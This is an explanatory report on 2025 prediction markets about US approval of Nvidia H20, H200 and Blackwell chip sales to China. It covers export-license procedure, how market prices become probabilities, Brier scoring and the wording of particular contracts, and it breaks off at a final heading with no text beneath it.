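# Prediction markets on US approval of Nvidia AI-chip sales to China, 2025

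## The chips, the export licenses and how the bets worked

Nvidia, a US company, designs the chips that run much of the world's artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which chips Nvidia may sell to China. In 2025 the Trump administration changed those limits several times. It stopped sales of the H20 chip, then agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue. It refused to allow sales of the newer Blackwell generation, but in December it agreed to sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20.

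People bet on these decisions while officials were still making them. Kalshi and Polymarket took real money, Manifold used play money, and Metaculus collected forecasts without any trading. Each site turned its users' opinions into a percentage, whose meaning depended on the chip named in the question, the government action that would settle it, and how the site worked.

### Four chips

Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, dates the controls to October 2022, when the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese buyers, a version of its flagship H100 with slower links between chips. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* reports that the government banned the H800 too in October 2023. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY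 POD* that Nvidia designed its next chip, the H20, to fall just below the new limits and sold it from the beginning of 2024.

The export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) puts chips of the H200's type at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). A chip with a TPP above 1,600 is controlled if it also has more than 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon, the threshold applied in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The H20 is above the first threshold and below the second.

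The other important figure is memory bandwidth, the terabytes of data that can move on and off the chip each second (TB/s). In the table, the TPP scores of the H20 and H200 come from Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025). The Institute for Progress estimated the B30A figures from press reports. It put the B30A at half of the B300 on both measures, so the B300 row doubles the B30A figures.

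| Chip | Computing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth | Legal status for China at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | On sale without a license |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 TB/s | License needed, refusal the default |
| B30A | about 30,000 | 4.0 TB/s | None yet: not publicly known |
| B300 | about 60,000 | about 8 TB/s | Above the limits, license needed |

Press accounts of the B30A, such as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*, appeared only in August 2025.

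The H20 has only about a seventh of the H200's TPP, and it is much more useful for running finished models (inference) than for training new ones. In *Ban the H20*, Somala attributes this to memory speed. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every new token, the chip has to fetch from memory a stored record of all the tokens before it, and that record grows with the length of the text. The processors spend most of this time waiting, and Somala puts their typical utilisation at about 10% while a model generates text, against 30 to 50% in training. Faster memory therefore helps text generation much more than faster arithmetic does, and the H20's memory moves 4.0 TB/s, compared with 3.4 for the H100. According to Somala, the H20 generates 20% more tokens per second at peak than the H100, which has nearly seven times its TPP.

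The 20% figure deserves some caution because it probably began as a calculation from specifications. It dates back at least to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which was published before the H20 entered mass production. The figure also depends on the task. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek redesigned its models to shrink the stored record by more than 90%, which makes computing power the bottleneck again for short and medium texts, though memory still limits performance on long ones.

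Heim says the 2023 rules did not restrict memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 the best memory available. McGuire, however, lists bandwidth as a controlled parameter alongside total processing performance (TPP). Heim's account better fits the period through 2024, when Nvidia openly sold the H20 with 4 TB/s of bandwidth.

The two measures also rank the chips that Washington argued over later in the year differently. The B30A has nearly twice the TPP of the H200, but the H200 has 20% more bandwidth. For a company building a data center, the price of the whole cluster matters more than either number. Khan and colleagues estimated that matching American training clusters would cost Chinese labs roughly 50% extra with H200s and 20% extra with B30As.

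### What counts as approval

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export licenses for chips. Its regulation on *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives BIS nine days after registering an application to act on it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a failure to reply as no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, which votes, then to a board under the Commerce secretary, and finally to the president. The whole process should take at most 90 days.

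It can take much longer, because the clock stops for many reasons, including checks on the buyer and talks with the applicant over conditions. In February 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association told members that licensing officers had put some applications in a "hold" status while the bureau's new leadership reviewed policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS did not give the other departments reviewing applications ready access to all the relevant information. Officials in those departments also complained that BIS had sometimes dropped agreed license conditions without consulting them.

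Outsiders see almost none of the license review. A former chair of the Operating Committee wrote in an article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that even the applicant learns only the decision, not the details behind it. Someone betting on an Nvidia license therefore had no docket to follow and had to rely on leaks and what the company and officials chose to say.

Bettors also had to know which official act they were betting on. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would get permission to sell the H200 to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). This announcement stated an intention but did not itself make any shipment lawful. A rule published in January 2026 replaced BIS's presumption of denial for H200 applications with case-by-case review, according to Introl's *BIS H200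 Export Policy Shift*. The rule still did not authorise any particular sale, because the administration was to carry it out through individual licenses, as the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out. The chips can be exported only under such a license, which covers just the items, uses and parties named in the application and which BIS can revoke without notice.

BIS can tighten the controls even less formally, by sending a single company what officials call an "is-informed" letter, which says that a certain export now requires a license. The H20 "ban" of April 2025 was such a letter. Because it only imposed a license requirement, the government could later effectively lift the ban by granting licenses, without a new rule.

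A question on whether Trump would "allow" a chip could settle Yes months before a question on whether Nvidia held a license, or settle Yes even if the license question settled No.

### From a price to a probability

An event contract pays $1 if the stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a Yes share costs 20 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 30% expects to get back 30 cents and should buy. Someone who puts it at 10% should sell, or buy No at 80 cents. The price settles where the two sides balance, so people often read 20 cents as a 20% probability. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, state that this reading assumes traders are neutral about risk and a dollar later is worth as much as a dollar now.

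Fees are the simplest distortion in market prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's standard fee as 0.07 × C × p × (1 − p), where C is the number of contracts and p is the price in dollars. A hundred contracts at 20 cents cost $20 plus a fee of $1.12, so the buyer breaks even on average only if the true probability is about 21%. At 5 cents, the fee is nearly 7% of the stake.

Prices also depend on what traders could earn elsewhere while they wait for a market to settle. If everyone knows an event will not happen this year, a No share at 96 cents earns about 4% by December, and a trader who can get 4% on government bonds has no reason to pay more for it. Yes can therefore stay at 4 cents even though nobody expects the event to happen. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found a related pattern in political contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, whose prices tend to be too close to 50%.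 If that holds for a given question, a price of 20 cents implies a probability somewhat below 20%.

Thin trading is harder to correct for. When little money has changed hands, one small order can move the price without any news, and other traders may have too little to gain from moving it back. The evidence that prices are well calibrated comes from busy markets. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) judged 515 of 679 Polymarket contracts well calibrated a week before they ended, but it drew them from the thousand deepest markets in its data, so it doesn't show that a market with a few thousand dollars in it is well calibrated.

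A contract's price also depends on its deadline. One week before the US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, Polymarket's contract for a strike by that date stood at 20 cents, while the one for a strike by December 31 stood at 75. Fan and colleagues divide the first price by the second to get a chance of about 27% that a strike, if it came by the end of the year, would come by February 28. A contract with a near deadline can therefore have a low price even when traders think the event is likely to happen later.

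Fan and colleagues found that, across Polymarket, only about one eighth of the information in such prices concerned timing. A day before the first public report, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events. They were on the right side for all 51 scheduled central-bank rate decisions. Export-control decisions look more like the geopolitical events, since the president's decisions on chips had no announced dates.

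### Four sites and a score

Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. Buyers and sellers post offers in dollars, the exchange matches them, and Kalshi itself determines the outcome under the contract's rules.

Polymarket also matches offers, but its users pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and a public blockchain records every trade. If one person bids 20 cents for Yes and another bids 80 cents for No, the system takes the combined dollar and creates one share of each. Unlike Kalshi, Polymarket settles bets through UMA, a blockchain-based arbitration system. Someone proposes an outcome, anyone may dispute it during a set window, and holders of UMA's token vote on disputes.

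People on Manifold trade in mana, a site currency. A formula sets the prices of Yes and No and adjusts them with each purchase, so people can buy either at any time, even in a market with only a handful of participants. The displayed percentage in a quiet market may be little more than the last trader's opinion. Whoever wrote the question normally decides how it resolves.

Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities instead of buying and selling contracts, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus staff resolve the questions, and the site scores each forecaster. Forecasters pay no trading fees and tie up no money, but someone with unusually good evidence cannot stake more on it, and their forecast counts as one among many.

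A common way to grade all of them is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer turns out to be No and 0.64 if it is Yes, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Forecasters can get a decent average without knowing anything about the individual questions. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets ended No, so anyone who had forecast a 26% chance of Yes on every one would have averaged about 0.19.

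### Had DeepSeek used banned chips?

An early Polymarket contract on Nvidia chips in China shows how much the written rules can matter. In January 2025 DeepSeek's models impressed the industry, and rumours spread that the company owned far more Nvidia hardware than it admitted. Polymarket users could bet on whether DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, shows that 1,270 traders generated about $387,000 in volume.

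Under the rules, which were stricter than the headline, the market would resolve Yes only if it was "confirmed" by 11:59 pm Eastern time on February 28, 2025 that DeepSeek had developed an AI model with Nvidia hardware banned from export to China. A definitive statement from the US government or Nvidia would count as confirmation, as would a consensus of credible reporting. A trader who was certain that DeepSeek had smuggled chips could therefore still sensibly buy No, expecting that nobody would prove it within weeks.

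The word "banned" was also ambiguous, because the rules did not specify whether the ban had to be in force when DeepSeek got the chips. As Allen told a congressional committee, DeepSeek reported in its own paper that it had trained its V3 model on H800s. The H800 was legal to export until the US banned it in October 2023. A literal reading of the rules could therefore have made the paper grounds for a Yes.

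Traders did not read them that way. In the last trades on Struct's list, No shares sold for 99.9 cents and Yes shares for 0.1 cents. One account paid about $7,885 for No shares that could earn it at most $8, and another bought 3,333 Yes shares for $3.33. Struct's list ends before the formal settlement, but such prices are typical of a contract that everyone expects to resolve No. They are a bad guide to the odds that DeepSeek had the chips. Manifold ran a similar question, *Did DeepSeek lie about the GPU compute budget*, with a rule that insufficient evidence meant No, and it resolved No.

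In April 2025, NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) said its research group had no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls, and warned that it is difficult to determine from a finished model what hardware trained it. Three sources later told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban. Nvidia denied this and said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwells, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). In February 2026, almost a year after the contract's deadline, a senior administration official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on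 Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

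## The H20 questions, from the April 2025 ban to the 15% deal

### From ban to license

DeepSeek's success raised Chinese demand for the H20, the best chip Nvidia could still sell in China. By February 2025, Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's parent company ByteDance were all ordering more of them, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. On April 9, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license for these sales, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this on April 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing that listed companies use to report important news.

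The requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. Officials said they imposed it because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress argued that this had probably already happened, because Tencent had put H20s in a facility where it trained a large model.

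Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold chips and purchase commitments. News reports kept repeating that number, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to the results Nvidia (2025) published on May 28. The company had also been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s by the end of April, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

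Nellis and Freifeld noted in April that it was unclear whether the government would grant any licenses at all. The first public sign that it would came on July 14, when Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting Beijing at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang and other technology executives had lobbied Trump to allow the sales and warned that the controls could push other countries toward Chinese AI.

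Trade talks seem to have mattered at least as much as lobbying, so a forecast of the H20 decision based on chip policy alone would have left out an important factor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both linked the approval to negotiations over rare earths, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Fortune editor Gordon (2025) explains in *U.S.-China chip war* that China produces about 90% of these metals and had stopped exporting them in retaliation for Trump's tariffs.

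The July assurance was not yet a license, and the decision had opponents. One was John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, who wrote to Lutnick on July 18 that the Commerce Department had been right to ban the H20 and "must hold the line" (S&P Global, 2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the department began reviewing applications only in late July. On August 8, a US official told Reuters that the department had started to issue licenses. South China Morning Post's *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*, which carried the story, did not specify how many licenses there were or which buyers they covered.

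### The 15% share

On Monday, August 11, Trump confirmed press reports that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, a rival US chip designer, agreed to the same terms for its MI308 chip.

Accounts differ on whether the deal or the licenses came first. Gordon dates the agreement to the weekend of August 9 and 10, after the first licenses. Oelofse (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*, puts the deal before the licenses. The order bears on whether Nvidia had to pay to get its licenses. Gordon writes that the companies agreed to the 15% share in exchange for licenses, but he also quotes Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, who saw it as an add-on to a decision the trade talks had already produced.

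The legal objection is that the government's 15% share of revenue amounts to a tax on exports, which Article I of the US Constitution forbids. The government may charge exporters a fee for a service, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court refused to treat a harbor charge on exports as such a fee, because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the port. The share looks open to the same criticism, since a license for a billion dollars' worth of chips need not cost more to process than a license for a million dollars' worth. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing system, also bars fees for processing license applications.

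One could argue that the payment is not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it voluntarily. This is much less convincing if Nvidia could not have gotten the licenses without paying.

Officials mostly defended the policy on other grounds. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it to other industries. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Trump called the H20 "an old chip that China already has". According to Rhodium Group, the administration also argued that a fixed performance limit would give Huawei the Chinese market once Huawei could make a chip that reached it. Except for Bessent's remark, these are reasons to sell the chip and don't explain what entitles the government to part of the proceeds.

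Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, objected to the charge itself, which he thought would signal to China and US allies that American security principles were negotiable for a fee. S&P Global reported that Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, worried that the government could now single out other leading technology companies for similar charges.

Kress said on August 27 that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but that the government had not published a regulation codifying it. Nvidia warned in a filing, quoted in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025), that any request for a percentage of its revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors who did not have to pay. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses, so there was no revenue to share. Kress thought sales could reach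 $2 billion to $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, which would have made the government's share $300 million to $750 million.

A bet on whether the 15% share was "in effect" on August 31 would have been very hard to settle. The president had confirmed it, but no regulation required it and Nvidia had no licensed sales to pay it on.

### Nineteen traders on Manifold

The only H20 policy question with surviving prices is on Manifold, the play-money site. *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* was to resolve Yes if the law prohibited Nvidia from exporting H20s to China on August 31, 2025, and No if there was no such prohibition "or if any licenses for export to China are in effect" on that date.

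The clause about licenses made the question much easier to settle. The H20 had needed a license since April, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a license requirement is a prohibition when nobody has a license. Under the clause, one license for one Chinese buyer was enough to resolve the question to No, even if every other buyer was still waiting and Nvidia had shipped nothing.

According to the background note under the question, Nvidia announced in July that it had received government approval to resume sales. The company had actually reported only an assurance that licenses would be granted.

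These figures come from two stored copies of the page. The mana amounts are apparently the volume, and the last column is based on the assumption that the answer was No.

| Copy stored | Probability of Yes | Traders | Mana | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | 20% | 15 | Ṁ576 | 0.04 |
| September 13 | 10% | 19 | Ṁ668 | 0.01 |

The 10% in the later copy probably dates from August, because trading on Manifold normally stops on a question's closing date, which here was August 31.

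If the first copy was up to date, traders put the chance of a continued block at 20% five days before the news of the first licenses. That seems sensible. Nvidia had the government's assurance, but BIS reviews can take months and a congressional committee chair was demanding that the department keep the ban.

The 10% is harder to defend if it comes from the last days of August. By then Kress had said publicly that some Chinese customers had received licenses. BIS could still have revoked them, but a one-in-ten chance of that within four days looks too high. Traders had little reason to correct the price, because buying No at 90% would earn at most 11% in play money. Only four more people traded between the two copies, and the mana total rose by Ṁ92, less than a tenth of the Ṁ1,000 that the site offered to new users.

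Neither copy shows a resolution, though the second dates from almost two weeks after the deadline. Under the rules, the answer should clearly be No. Nvidia's August filing, which Capital Brief quotes, confirms that the government granted licenses that month. In November, S&P Global still described the company as approved to sell the H20 in China.

Both Brier scores are low, but they are very weak evidence of how accurate Manifold's traders were. A No was only 1.6 times as likely if the true chance of a block was 20% as it was if the chance was 50% (0.8 against 0.5), so the outcome hardly helps to tell a good forecast from a coin toss. Someone who knew nothing about chips and used Polymarket's overall rate of 26% Yes as their forecast would have scored about 0.07. The second price isn't a separate test, because it concerns the same event and traders had more news by then.

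Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have listed a contract on H20 licenses, so there is no real-money price to compare with Manifold's or to show how traders reacted to the announcements of July 14 and August 8.

### Betting on words

In August 2025, Polymarket users bet real money on what would be said on Nvidia's earnings call. *What will be said during Nvidia Q2 2025 earnings call?* was a group of 14 markets, each about one word or term. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, puts their total volume at $120,000. A market resolved Yes if anyone on the call used its term in any context, including as a plural or possessive.

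The market on "China" drew about $13,000 and resolved Yes, according to Accrue's *Will anyone say "China" during the Q2 2025 Nvidia earnings call?* The trades listed there include Yes shares at 98.5 cents and No shares at 2.1 cents, so those traders had almost no doubt about the result. The word counted whether the news was good or bad, and analysts were bound to ask about China if Nvidia's executives didn't bring it up. Kress used both "China" and "H20" in her prepared remarks, partly to say that Nvidia had shipped no H20s under its new licenses for China.

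Traders could place similar bets on the November 19 call. Orrery, another tracking site, shows Polymarket's contract on whether Nvidia would say "H20" rising 11.5 points within 24 hours to 100 cents. The last part of the rise may have come after someone had already said the word.

Kalshi ran its own version with a narrower rule, counting only words spoken by Nvidia's representatives or the call's operator. Quiver Quantitative put the market's volume at 62,947 since October 29 and the implied chance that one of them would say "Trump" at 1%, down from 8% the day before. That drop does not indicate any change in the odds that the president would approve a chip.

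These markets are easy to write and settle because there is a recording and a fixed date. A license decision at BIS had neither, which may partly explain why markets on the words attracted so much more trading than markets on the policy.

### Beijing discourages buyers

The licenses gave Nvidia permission to sell, but the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy. In late July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 posed security risks. Gordon connects the summons to a suggestion by Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, that chips could contain location tracking to combat smuggling. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors.

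Chinese authorities also sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Kawa's *Nvidia reportedly halts H20 production after Chinese security decree clouds demand outlook* cites a report that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent not to buy the chip.

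Lutnick probably made matters worse by dismissing the H20 in July as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Chinese officials found the remark "deeply insulting", according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune. But Beijing also had a more lasting motive, since every company that turned down an H20 was a potential customer for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

In August, Wang, the Futurum researcher, expected private companies to buy the vast majority of the chips and doubted that official guidelines would stop them, because they needed the hardware to train their models. Nvidia's actions soon suggested that the pressure was working. It told two suppliers to suspend work on the H20, according to Kawa, who cites The Information. Huang said in Taipei that the company was winding down production and seeking US approval for a more powerful successor.

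Tom's Hardware later reported that buyers widely canceled contracts after the August guidance. A forecaster who correctly predicted the US licenses but assumed that sales would follow would have been badly wrong. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*, H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. That was 2.5% of the low end of Kress's range.

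## Blackwell refused and the H200 approved, October to December 2025

### Mixed signals on Blackwell

The H20 was selling badly, so Nvidia needed a better chip to offer Chinese buyers. Trump had already said at his August 11 press conference that he might let Nvidia sell a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%, according to Capital Brief's *Trump opens door to Nvidia Blackwell China sales*. The B30A, with half the B300's performance, would have matched the largest cut he mentioned.

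It was unclear whether the B30A existed. Hamid's *White House says scaled-down AI chips for China won't be allowed* cites a report by The Information that Nvidia had given samples of the chip to several Chinese companies. But an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that "there is no product called B30A planned, designed, or produced". Anyone writing a prediction market on the B30A would have had to decide how it should resolve if Nvidia got permission to sell a similar chip under another name.

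Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chief Still Hopes to Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025) reported that Trump said before the meeting that they would discuss Blackwell, and said afterwards that they had not. Asked the next day whether Nvidia intended to sell Blackwell chips in China, Huang replied, "I don't know. I hope so someday." A congressional staffer quoted by Fortune (2025) compared the uncertainty over Trump's position to a fog of war. Within hours of the meeting, House members introduced a bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before buyers in China. The Senate had already passed an earlier version.

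In a CBS interview a few days later, Trump said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", according to 3DTested's *Trump says no Blackwell chips to be sold to China*. He also said he would let China deal with Nvidia for other chips, which left room for a weakened Blackwell. Around November 7, Interactive Brokers' *Trump Trade* (2025) summarised reports that the White House had told federal agencies it would not permit the scaled-down chip either. Huang said there were no active talks about selling Blackwell to China.

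Two weeks later, on Friday, November 21, Bloomberg News reported that officials were having early discussions about selling the H200 to China. The following Monday, Lutnick confirmed that Trump was considering sales of advanced Nvidia chips and would make the final decision himself, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

On December 4, senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required the Commerce Department to deny licenses for such chips for 30 months. The bill showed that Trump would face opposition in his own party, but it could not pass in time to stop the decision, which came days later.

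### The December 8 post

The news site Semafor reported on December 8 that the government would allow H200 sales, and Trump confirmed it soon afterwards on Truth Social, his social network. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) gives the main terms. Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, the US government would take 25%, and other American chipmakers could get the same treatment. *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* (Boak, 2025) reports that the deal did not include Blackwell or its successor, Rubin. Trump also said that he had told Xi about the deal and that Xi had responded favourably.

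The post left out how many chips Nvidia could sell. It also left out the conditions, beyond a promise that they would allow for "continued strong National Security", according to Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The formal rule came only in January 2026.

The government would receive $250 million on a billion dollars of sales, compared with $150 million under the H20 deal. Reporters called this share a cut or a surcharge. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it an export tax, which critics of the H20 deal had said the Constitution forbids.

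### What people could bet on

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have listed a contract with a 2025 deadline on whether the US would approve the H200, the B30A or any other Blackwell chip. Manifold had two play-money questions on Blackwell, one of which ended in 2025, but apparently none on approval of the H200.

No price history survives for the two Manifold questions. Their prices appear only in three undated copies of another Manifold page, *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*, which listed the two questions as related. The amount traded on that page's question, about the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, shows the order of the copies.

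| Copy | Mana traded on the TSMC question | US permits B200 sales before the end of 2025 | US permits Blackwell sales before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Ṁ1,937 | 8% | 35% |
| Middle | Ṁ2,387 | 8% | 44% |
| Latest | about Ṁ6,200 | not listed | 11% |

The B200 is a full-strength Blackwell chip. Going by the question's title, the December 8 post could not have resolved it as Yes, because Trump had excluded Blackwell. Nothing else that happened in 2025 would have either, so the answer should be No, and a forecast of 8% would have a Brier score of about 0.006. That score is good, but the question was easy, because Trump had never offered China a full-strength Blackwell chip and had explicitly refused to in early November.

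The other question also covered weakened chips such as the B30A. Permission for the B200 in 2025 would have settled both questions as Yes, so the gap between their probabilities (27 points in the earliest copy and 36 in the middle one) reflects the other question's extra months and the chance of a deal on a weaker Blackwell. By the latest copy, Manifold traders had cut the probability to 11%.

Without dates, nobody can tell whether either the November refusal or the December post caused that fall in price. The post could plausibly have moved the price either way. It showed that Trump was willing to sell China much better chips than before, but it also gave Nvidia an alternative to Blackwell and again ruled out Blackwell sales.

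Three contracts with later deadlines show how much would have depended on the wording of a bet on the H200:

- Polymarket's 2026 contract in Struct's *Will Trump announce AI export control relief* needed only a definitive official announcement that the US would relax its controls. Had it been open in December, the post would probably have been enough for a Yes.
- A Kalshi contract on the H200 requires physical delivery to mainland China before 2027 and specifically excludes approvals, licenses and statements of intent. The post would not have counted.
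- Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* requires Nvidia to begin selling its best chips there as it did before the 2022 controls. The post fails this test twice, since the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip and a promise of permission is not a sale.

Traders showed plenty of interest in US-China trade that autumn. Struct's *US-China tariff agreement before 90-day deadline* lists a Polymarket contract, ending on November 10, that drew $944,000 in volume from 1,762 traders. That contract could not have substituted for one on chips, because Trump won a trade truce in October without offering any chips and approved the H200 six weeks later.

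The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday* suggests that Polymarket and Kalshi may not have the right questions. One important question it gives as an example is whether selling US chips to China will help China win the AI race. That question would be very hard to turn into a contract, because people would have to agree on what winning means and on what would have happened without the sales. A contract asking "Will Trump announce by December 31 that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China?" would have been easy to write and settle.

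### Analysts and shareholders

Stock analysts had to estimate Nvidia's Chinese sales even without a contract. In the month to November 24, their estimate of its China revenue rose 14%, from $11.31 billion to $12.93 billion, according to S&P Global, which gives these as figures for the fiscal fourth quarter, ending in January 2026.

The estimates look far too high for a single quarter. Nvidia's China revenue was $5.5 billion in the quarter that ended in April, according to The Decoder, and $2.8 billion in the next, according to Fortune. The estimates make more sense for the whole fiscal year. The first two quarters came to $8.3 billion, so a full-year total of $12.93 billion would leave about $4.6 billion for the other two.

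During the month of the increase, the White House refused the B30A and news of the H200 talks came out. Analysts may have started to expect H200 sales, but the estimate can't be turned into a probability of approval. An extra $1.6 billion could reflect a 16-point rise in the chance of $10 billion in sales, an 80-point rise in the chance of $2 billion, or something unrelated to export licenses.

On February 25, 2026, Kress said that Nvidia had "yet to generate any revenue" from H200 sales to China, according to Webull. Any part of the estimate that relied on H200 sales before the end of January was therefore wrong. The rest could still have been right, because Nvidia also sells other products in China.

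Nvidia's share price was no better a measure of the odds of approval. The shares fell 0.3% on December 9, the day after the post, according to Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025). Sebastien Naji, an analyst at William Blair, thought the decision would probably raise revenue that fiscal year, but he would not raise his long-term estimates until there was evidence of Chinese orders. Investors had also known for over two weeks that an approval was possible. Someone who bought the stock on December 8 to bet on approval could have predicted the decision correctly and still lost money. An event contract's payout would have depended on the decision, not on its effect on Nvidia's profits.

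### Forecasting one man's decision

Between August and December, Trump considered a reduced Blackwell, refused it, and then approved the H200. In the autumn, officials discussed options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it all of them to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).

Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and that the choice was Trump's alone, so counting the advisers for and against would not have helped a trader much. Declared views and past decisions are more useful for forecasting a central bank, whose committee meets on fixed dates and votes. The only close precedent for Trump's choice was the H20 decision, and traders could read it either way, because he had approved that chip in return for a share of the revenue but most of the sales had not happened.

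Other parts of the government were not a reliable guide either. On December 9, one day after the post, federal prosecutors said they had disrupted a smuggling network that trafficked more than $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, including H200s. The US Attorney's Office warned that such chips risked "compromising America's technological edge". A trader who had expected that case might reasonably have thought approval less likely.

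The timing was also hard to predict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, saw "little strategic logic" in Trump waiting until six weeks after the truce to give Xi the chips for nothing. A forecaster who assumed Trump would trade the chips for concessions would have expected a decision in October or a much longer wait.

The people who had heard what Trump intended to do had the best information. Semafor reported the story before he posted it, so at least some of them were talking to reporters. If a contract on H200 approval had stood at 30 cents that morning, an official who knew the decision could have bought 10,000 Yes shares for $3,000 and collected $10,000. The $7,000 profit would have come from the people who sold the shares.

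Insider trading of this kind makes the price more accurate in the last hours before an announcement, but it also discourages other traders. When they suspect that a buyer knows the outcome, they offer fewer shares and ask more for them. This makes the market thinner and its price less reliable during the weeks when no one has inside knowledge.

The risk is real for White House news. In July 2026 Fortune reported that a White House teleprompter operator accused of profiting on Kalshi no longer worked for the government, and in August it reported that Kalshi was cracking down on insider trading. A teleprompter operator sees only the text of a speech in advance. Advisers had debated the chip decision for weeks, and far more people, at Nvidia and in two governments, could have known about it beforehand.

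### Would H200 sales hold back Huawei?

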